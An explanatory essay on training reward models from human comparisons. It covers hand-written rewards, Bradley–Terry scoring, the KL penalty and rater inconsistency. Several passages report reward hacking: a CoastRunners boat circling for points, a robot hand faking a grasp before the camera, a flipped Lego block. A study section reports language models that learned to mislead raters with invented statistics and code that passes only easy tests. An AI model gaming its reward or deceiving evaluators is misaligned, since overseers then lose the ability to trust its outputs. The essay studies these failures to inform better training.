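# Building reward models from human rankings when no correct answer exists

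## From a hand-written reward to one learned from rankings

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Researchers call the system the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions or producing outputs, and the formula the reward function. A reward model is a reward function that is learned rather than written by hand. To build one, developers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the answers. That model's predictions then serve as the reward.

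Some tasks do not need a learned reward, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable by program whenever they can. A program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. However, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of marking criteria for language models, no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Even where a checker exists, it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, treats checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback,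 not a replacement for it.

Interest in learned rewards is older than chat language models. Much of it grew out of problems with hand-written rewards, and the standard example is a boat race.

### The CoastRunners boat

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

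*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners. The team had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead of racing, the policy learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing its movements to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

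The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants. It was a reasonable proxy for human players, who mostly try to finish the race and hit targets on the way, so a high score is decent evidence that they raced well. The policy, however, was not trying to finish. As an invented example, suppose the whole course holds 1,000 points' worth of targets, and three targets worth 10 points each reappear in the lagoon every five seconds. A boat circling there gains 6 points a second, so in less than three minutes it has more points than any boat could get by finishing the course. An algorithm that raises the score will find the lagoon if it explores enough, and a better algorithm will find it sooner.

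A more careful designer could probably have avoided this particular failure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind survey of such failures, classed the CoastRunners targets as badly designed reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding the policy for steps along the way, because a reward that arrives only at the finish line is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer makes it "potential-based". A potential-based reward depends on changes in some quantity attached to the boat's position, such as the remaining distance to the finish. Ignoring discounting (counting later rewards for less), a boat that moves 50 metres closer and then drifts 50 metres back gets no net reward, and neither does a boat that goes round in circles.

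Other cases are harder to patch. Krakovna and colleagues also described a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy flipped the block over, raising that face. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are obvious once someone has seen the failure, but stacking two blocks is a very simple task, and nobody has a comparable list of conditions for a good summary.

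Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies besides taking more care. Designers could train the policy to copy demonstrations of people completing the course, and since nearly all people head for the finish, the policy would too. They could add human feedback, with a person rating whole episodes of play or sharing control with the agent. Or they could use transfer learning, training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward for this one, because racing games typically reward finishing. Clark and Amodei wrote that a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles, but they did not report testing this on CoastRunners.

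Clark and Amodei also warned that a neural network that infers rewards may have "unnatural" regions of high reward, which correspond to no reasonable goal in the real world. Their warning concerned transfer between games, but a reward model learned from rankings is normally a neural network too, and it extrapolates from a limited set of examples in much the same way. Moving from a written reward to a learned one therefore still leaves the designer with a proxy, though the designer can hope for a closer one.

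Six months before the CoastRunners post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave a more general analysis in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They separated cases in which the designer writes down the wrong objective from cases in which the designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult a person about it, but cannot practically evaluate it often. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes may close its eyes, and one rewarded for using bleach, because cleaning normally uses it up, may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connected the bleach case to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a metric stops being a good metric once people use it as a target. Their example of an objective that is hard to evaluate often was how happy users would be with the result after examining it for a few hours. No one can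 supply that judgement for every training example, so developers fall back on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible. One of their suggestions was to train a model to predict the users' judgement from a small number of samples. They also warned that a learned reward function may be open to exploitation if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

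### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

CoastRunners had a ground truth that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The boat either crossed the finish line or it did not, but the designers had rewarded something else. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that reinforcement learning developed around such problems in control theory and games, where a reward function can express a clear notion of success. Developers then applied the same methods to language, where success is less clearly defined.

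People often say that tasks whose reward is learned from rankings have no ground truth. The phrase conflates three situations, and a ranking means something different in each.

Some tasks have a correct answer, but checking it thousands of times during training would take too much work. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) gave the example of questions that would take a person a lot of research to verify. A rater who compares two answers to such a question is estimating a fact and can get it wrong. Raters made this kind of mistake in a robotics experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged it from video. The policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the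 scene to help raters judge depth. This improved the raters' judgements because whether the robot had grasped the object was a matter of fact.

In other tasks, people can recognise good performance but cannot specify what makes it good. The standard example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it by hand. They multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height, and also included a term for how hard its joints were working and a small term for backward drift. This reward produced a backflip, but the researchers judged it much less elegant than the one performed by the policy trained on human comparisons.

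People also hold different standards on some tasks, and summarization is a mild case. OpenAI observed that people trade conciseness against coverage differently, and that the preferred length depends on what the summary is for. One reader may want a single sentence and another all the details, and neither is wrong. The researchers added that their method can train a model towards a well-defined behaviour but cannot determine what that behaviour should be. They expected this to matter more on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

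Jason Wei, an AI researcher, drew part of this distinction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which lists properties that make a task easy to train on. The list separates "objective truth", meaning that everyone agrees what good solutions are, from whether solutions are fast to verify. Answers to the research question are slow to verify, and people don't fully agree on what makes a good summary. People generally agree on what a good backflip looks like and can judge one in seconds, but attempts to write a formula for it still fail. The backflip is the easiest of these cases for learning a reward from rankings, and it was the method's first well-known success.

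More time, better tools or more expert raters should improve the rankings for the research question, but they will not make two readers agree on how long a summary should be. Most requests to a chatbot mix all three problems. Advice about a medical symptom, for instance, makes claims that someone could check with enough effort, is written in a way that most people would recognise as clear or muddled, and strikes a balance between candour and reassurance on which sensible patients differ.

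### From comparisons to a reward

The usual procedure for learning a reward from rankings has four steps.

1. The developer gives the policy a prompt and samples two or more outputs.
2. A rater looks at two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one. This judgement is a comparison.
3. The developer trains a neural network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network until the outputs that raters picked tend to get the higher numbers, usually on the assumption that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one to the other (the Bradley–Terry model).
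4. The policy produces outputs to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

No people take part in the fourth step. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could provide, so the reward model scores all the outputs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that the procedure could work with deep neural networks on fairly complex tasks. In this version, the steps ran at the same time. While the policy practised, a person was sent pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and could choose one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The reward model kept retraining on the growing database of answers, and the policy kept training on the latest reward model. For most tasks, the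 raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal. They took three to five seconds per pair on average.

Most of the test tasks had a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the policy and used afterwards to score the result. This gave them an independent measure of how well the comparisons had conveyed the goal. In the standard version of the robotics tasks, an episode may end when the robot falls over, and a policy can learn from that alone that falling is bad. They removed such endings so that the human judgements were the only guidance.

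On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons for each, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as comparisons generated automatically from the true reward. On one task, a four-legged walker called Ant, human feedback did clearly better than automatic comparisons, apparently because the raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

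Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. In Enduro, a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets the player past another car, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one. Policies trained on their judgements beat the conventional algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in a companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, that the method did not work at all in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. Each result with real human feedback also came from a single training run, while the curves it was compared with averaged several runs.

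The backflip tested the method on the kind of task it was designed for, one with no existing reward function. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, during which the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The same approach taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons) and a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars, even though the game rewards overtaking them (about 1,300 comparisons). The researchers gave the feedback for these tasks themselves, and readers have to watch the videos to judge whether the behaviour is right.

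Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning from comparisons reduced human labour roughly a thousandfold compared with having a person score everything. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and the labels about $36 at the US minimum wage. The saving depended on people continuing to make comparisons as the policy changed, because policies trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned very odd behaviour.

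### Summaries, and the KL penalty

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the procedure to a task with no hidden score, summarising posts from the social network Reddit. Many of these posts end in a "TL;DR", a short summary by the post's author. Researchers usually trained a language model to imitate such reference summaries and graded it with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases an output shares with the reference. The OpenAI team regarded both as rough proxies for quality. A model that imitates people will also imitate their careless summaries, and an excellent summary can share few words with the reference.

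They began with a language model that had already learned to imitate the TL;DRs, collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained the policy for a million episodes. In each episode, the policy summarised one post and the reward model scored the summary. The reward model therefore scored about fifteen summaries for every human comparison.

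The training in this last stage included a term that the robotics experiments had not needed. Hopper's policy started from random movement, and there was no reason to keep it close to that. A language model starts out able to write English, and careless training can destroy the ability. Stiennon and colleagues therefore charged the policy for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they trained it to raise was

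$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy now gives to that summary, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the charge, and the team used 0.05. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm equals a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hence the name KL penalty.

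Suppose the policy is 100 times more likely than the starting model to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23. To offset it, the reward model's score for that summary must be at least 0.23 higher than its scores for the alternatives. If the policy and the starting model are equally likely to write the summary, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty.

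The policy that maximises the average of $R$ gives each summary a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Its odds between two summaries are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by $e$ raised to the score difference divided by $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7, and a difference of 1 multiplies them by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. A real training run stops well short of that optimum, but the calculation shows that a small $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model's odds only where the reward model gives outputs similar scores, and that large score differences override those odds.

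Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, since the penalty is large when the policy concentrates all its probability on a few outputs. They also used it to keep the policy's summaries similar to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores are somewhat reliable. This second use partly addresses the 2016 worry about unnatural regions of high reward. Such regions still exist, but the policy is penalized for moving toward them. When the researchers weakened the penalty far enough, the summaries got worse while the reward model continued to score them well.

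With the penalty at its ordinary setting, the results were strong for their time. Raters compared each model's summaries with the TL;DRs that the posters had written, so 50 percent would mean parity. They preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on human feedback, 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times its size, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43 percent, so changing the training goal helped more than a tenfold increase in size.

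Some of the advantage came from length. Raters tended to like longer summaries, and the policies drifted towards the maximum length the researchers allowed. For a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, OpenAI reported a preference rate of 70 percent, which fell to 65 percent after a correction for length, so length explains a minority of the gain. The models were also being compared with Reddit users' own TL;DRs, which are not written with great care, and the researchers doubted that their models had reached human level. Because of the cost, they did not test spending the same money on carefully written summaries for the model to imitate. The comparison with the larger model therefore shows that human feedback beat imitation of the available summaries, but not how it would compare with imitation of good ones.

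In the robotics work, Christiano and colleagues could use the hidden score to check whether their raters had conveyed the right goal, but the summaries had no such score. Human preferences supplied both the training signal and the 61 percent result. If the raters shared a blind spot, such as a preference for longer summaries or a failure to notice invented details, it would have raised both the reward and the test result. The researchers caught one such effect with the length correction because they thought to measure it.

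## Why outputs are hard to rank

The reward model learns about quality only from raters' comparisons, so it matters whether each comparison reflects a real difference that the rater noticed.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to use their savings to pay off a mortgage early, and a rater has to choose between two answers. The answers might give the same advice in slightly different words. They might disagree about a tax rule that the rater has no time to look up. Or one might be blunt and the other gentle, and the rater has never thought about which tone they prefer from a chatbot. In each case the rater can still pick an answer, and the dataset will record the same thing, that A is better than B.

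The best way to handle a pair that is hard to rank depends on why it is hard. If the outputs are nearly equal, the choice hardly matters, and letting raters mark a tie solves most of the problem. If the rater cannot check a claim, more time or a more expert rater should help. If the rater has no settled preference, more time may only produce a different answer, and the developer would do better to ask a narrower question or leave the pair out.

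### Why developers ask for comparisons

A developer could instead ask raters to score one output at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on robotics tasks and new behaviours such as a backflip. They reported this from experience and published no measurement of it.

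Comparing two clips may be easier than scoring them one at a time, because the rater can see both and doesn't have to remember a scale. A rater who gives 7 out of 10 to the first clumsy backflip leaves little room for higher scores as the policy improves, and might give the same clip a 3 the following week.

Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons, but a program supplied both in place of people. On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. Because the program never misjudged a clip, these results show which format a network learns from more easily, but not whether people are better at scoring or comparing.

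Comparisons also discard information, because A can be better than B whether both are excellent or both are terrible. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, that almost every developer still trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some interfaces recover part of the lost information by asking how much better the preferred output is. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced them to favour one output. Other interfaces use a five-point scale whose midpoint means "about the same".

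Lambert's general argument for using human rankings is that judging answers is far easier than writing them. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one themselves, but only if they can see what makes it better.

### How much to show the rater

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happened, and to ignore how the robot or player had got into its situation. For the one-legged Hopper, contractors were to compare movement to the right first and use height to break ties. Those who judged Atari games had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

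Raters had separate buttons for clips that were about equally good ("tie") and clips they could not compare ("can't tell"). The instructions for the pendulum task told them to expect many ties, when both pendulums had fallen over, and many "can't tells", when a pendulum was off the side of the screen. The researchers treated a tie as evidence that the clips were equally good and left "can't tell" responses out of the data. Many interfaces for comparing language model outputs offer only one of these buttons, or neither.

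The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. In the robotics tasks, getting the same results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. When clips were very short, raters also spent much of their time working out what was going on.

Suppose a rater needs two seconds to understand the scene and one more second for each second of footage. A half-second clip then takes 2.5 seconds to judge and a two-second clip takes 4, so four times the footage takes only 60 percent longer. This advantage disappears with much longer clips, because judging time grows almost in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip at which judging time had started to grow this way, and settled on about a second and a half.

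That clip length was probably wrong for Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour while avoiding enemies. The policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. When a program with access to the score made the comparisons instead, the policy learned more slowly than one trained on the real score but eventually did nearly as well. The method could therefore learn Qbert from short clips, which suggests that the problem was the human comparisons. The clips may have confused people, but Christiano and colleagues also mentioned labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons for weaker results with human feedback on Atari games in general. They reported no run with longer Qbert clips, so the first explanation is plausible but untested.

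### Outputs that are nearly equal

In a lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that two leading models wrote in February 2025, and asks which is better. Both are cheerful poems about a fish that finds its small world in a bowl exciting. Many readers would have trouble choosing, and their choice would matter little.

If raters choose at random between two equally good poems, about half will pick each, and a reward model fitted to these choices will correctly give the poems similar scores. But raters may be swayed by something irrelevant, such as length. Raters of the Reddit summaries, for example, tended to favour longer ones. If 60 percent of raters pick the longer of two equally good outputs, the reward model will learn to score longer outputs higher. A tie button reduces this risk if raters use it.

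### Outputs that the rater cannot check

It is difficult to measure how often raters are fooled on a task with no answer key. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore used tasks that had one and withheld it from the raters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. In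 both tasks, raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

Raters judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated how the students tested programs. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

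| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that was correct. On the reading task, raters' verdicts were only slightly more accurate than chance (50%) before training, and less accurate than chance after training with one of the reward models.

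The errors were harder to find after training, and the raters were not simply trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. After training, they consistently supported the wrong answer and included invented statistics that raters found convincing. Some of the trained model's programs passed every test a student wrote but failed most of the full set. In one case, a student's first test exposed only the untrained model's program, although that program passed 58 percent of the full tests and the trained model's passed 27 percent.

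Other researchers later examined the code and argued that much of the effect came from an unrealistic set-up. During training on the reading task, the policy received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which was usually too little to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not reward an answer for being true. The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original training had not improved it.

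The original team replied that cutting off long inputs is common in this kind of training, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. When the critics used the shortened passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy fell considerably, but training no longer reduced it. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or the programming experiment.

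The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it has much less bearing on how well the raters could check the outputs. The raters had the whole passage and were still wrong about two times in five before any reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness, and its wrong outputs fooled people far less often, which supports the view that the problem is rewarding what looks right.

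Raters in the experiment judged whether a single output was correct, not which of two was better. A second output could help, because if the two contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the rater knows which point to check. But a rater who cannot check that point still has to choose, and is likely to choose the answer that sounds more convincing.

### Raters without a settled preference

In the reading task, each rater was looking for an answer that existed. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raised the separate problem that a rater may have no preference to report. They drew on about sixty years of research into surveys and decision-making to sort raters' responses into four types, each with its own test.

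- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but responds because the task demands it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random answers. The test is to show a rater the same item again later.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", for example, though the two mean the same. The test is to change the wording but not the meaning.
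- A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or stops reading carefully. Swapping the order of two outputs can expose raters who just click on the first one, and an obviously broken output can expose raters who are not reading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they choose in practice.

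Constructed preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. A non-attitude reflects no underlying preference, so they recommend leaving it out or giving it less weight.

These tests miss cases where raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. To detect this, developers have to interview raters or statistically compare how different groups answer the same question.

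Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. One person scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

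To estimate how common this was, they collected pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of the pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 percent (240 of 673). In a much wider pool of similar PRISM pairs, the rate was 55 percent, so it depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

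Both rates include differences that a careful rater should produce. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Most of the others had the same prompt but different replies, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. One pair consisted of a request for ways to win the trust of children under 12 and the same request about teenagers, and the researchers thought the first should get the higher harm score. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected.

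A better estimate comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent. On those pairs, 17 percent of responses differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5 percent for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24 percent for the reactor prompts. The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, because one asks how to raise reactivity rapidly and the other asks how to maximise power output, which could sound less dangerous to someone who knows little about reactors.

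Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the 44 strictest cases in PRISM, in which the prompt, reply and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Every case was in the sample because its scores were inconsistent, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot use it to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

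The classification also relied on judgement, because a case counted as a non-attitude largely when the coder could not think of a plausible preference behind it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks fell into this group, but the criteria made that outcome likely. The rater who scored "Hello" may instead not have known what 10 or 100 should mean for a greeting. If so, the "Hello" scores illustrate the weakness of scoring that led Christiano and colleagues to use comparisons, and the same rater might have pressed "tie" quite reliably if shown two greetings.

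### What happens when the unsteady raters are removed

Inconsistent raters can change which prompts are labelled harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, labelled a prompt harmful if a majority scored its harm above 50, and then repeated this without the less consistent half of the raters. The label changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out like random error.

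However, "inconsistent" here means that a person's scores varied a lot across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's scores. The researchers used this measure because they did not have repeat ratings of the same item. A rater might score three self-harm prompts 20, 50 and 90 because one is a request for safety advice and another is a request for instructions. This rater will tend to look less consistent than one who scores all three about 85, but may have thought harder about each prompt.

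The simulation therefore shows that harm labels depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the excluded raters had no preferences. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the labels for 17 prompts, while keeping only the less consistent half changed them for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### Objections, and the missing evidence on comparisons

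Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for instance by estimating each person's error rate. They reply that such models treat uninformative responses and responses that depend on wording as different amounts of the same noise, when the first should be discarded and the second call for a better question. They add that the errors lean towards permissive harm scores, a bias that ordinary noise models handle badly. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on the disputed measure of inconsistency.

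Random errors average out over many raters, but if one wording makes most people more lenient, adding raters only makes the biased average more precise. The average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so at least some of the effect remained after averaging over about 90 people.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. But they give no separate figures for the people who passed, and attention may also vary with content, since a rater who concentrates on a question about a reactor may lose focus on the tenth greeting.

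To limit the cost, they propose showing each rater only a small share of earlier items again. In their example, repeating 5 percent of a 10,000-item job adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They argue that human feedback remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as training relies more on checkable rewards. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in practice or how much they affect the finished models.

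Both datasets consist of scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two outputs is sometimes more direct than scoring them, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. But older experiments they cite found that people may choose A over B and yet rate B higher, so evidence about one method does not automatically apply to the other.

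Their own formula describes the evidence that would settle the matter. Show rater $a$ a set of pairs $X_{\text{rep}}$ on two occasions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and calculate the share of pairs on which the rater makes the same choice:

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbf{1}[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)]$$

Here $r_a(x,c)$ is the rater's choice on pair $x$ on occasion $c$, and the bracket is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. A rater who makes the same choice both times on 18 of 20 pairs scores 0.9, and one who guesses scores about 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify very inconsistent raters but leaves a wide margin of error. With 20 pairs, about 6 percent of raters who guess every time will still repeat their first choice on 14 or more.

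A low score on repeated pairs can have more than one cause. Even a rater with firm standards will switch between two outputs that are almost equally good, so some of the repeated pairs should have an obvious winner. If a rater is consistent on those pairs but inconsistent on questions of tone or politics, the likely cause is an unsettled preference. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about specific qualities separately or telling raters which quality should take priority.

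A high score for consistency doesn't prove good judgement. A rater who believes an invented statistic once will probably believe it again, and will get a perfect score. Only someone with the time or knowledge to check the statistic can discover the mistake.

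## Turning rankings into a score

Raters choose between outputs, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each one. Most developers convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each comparison as a match between two players, where the result depends on each player's fixed strength and some luck.

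### From choices to a loss

Give each output $i$ a strength $p_i$ above zero, and let its chance of beating output $j$ equal its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

An output three times as strong as its rival wins 75 percent of the time. A neural network can produce negative numbers, which cannot serve as strengths. The usual remedy, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* follows, is to write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

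$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. A score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

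To train the reward model, developers penalise it according to how improbable it made the rater's actual choice. If the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scored the preferred output 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scored that output 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss, and the push on the gap between the two scores equals the probability the model gave to the output the rater rejected. That push is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. This is logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

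We can also calculate the score gap from the share of raters who prefer each output. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. A split of 90 to 10 implies a gap of 2.2, and 99 to 1 implies 4.6. If all 100 prefer A, no finite gap fits best, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows.

This sounds like a fatal problem, because in a typical dataset only one rater judges each pair, so every pair is unanimous. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared in more than 1.7 million matches, enough to estimate each model's strength separately. A reward-model dataset of $N$ outputs often has only $N/2$ comparisons, and the reward model must also score outputs that nobody has compared.

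The method works because the network computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair also applies to similar pairs. If raters prefer the more detailed answer in 73 percent of otherwise similar pairs, the network can learn to score the more detailed answer about 1 point higher, even though each pair has only one label. A network with enough capacity can still memorise individual pairs and exaggerate the gaps between their scores. Christiano and colleagues limited this with a penalty on large weights, which they adjusted until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. Sun and colleagues concluded from their analysis that developers should compare outputs fairly close in quality, because estimates of the gap become unstable when raters nearly always prefer one output.

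### Why scores need a zero point

Suppose the reward model gives two answers to the mortgage question scores of 2 and 1, and gives two goldfish poems −5 and −6. Adding 100 to both poems' scores leaves their gap at 1, so the model's predictions and loss stay the same. This is true for any constant added to all the scores for a single prompt. The comparisons are therefore no evidence that the mortgage answers are better than the poems.

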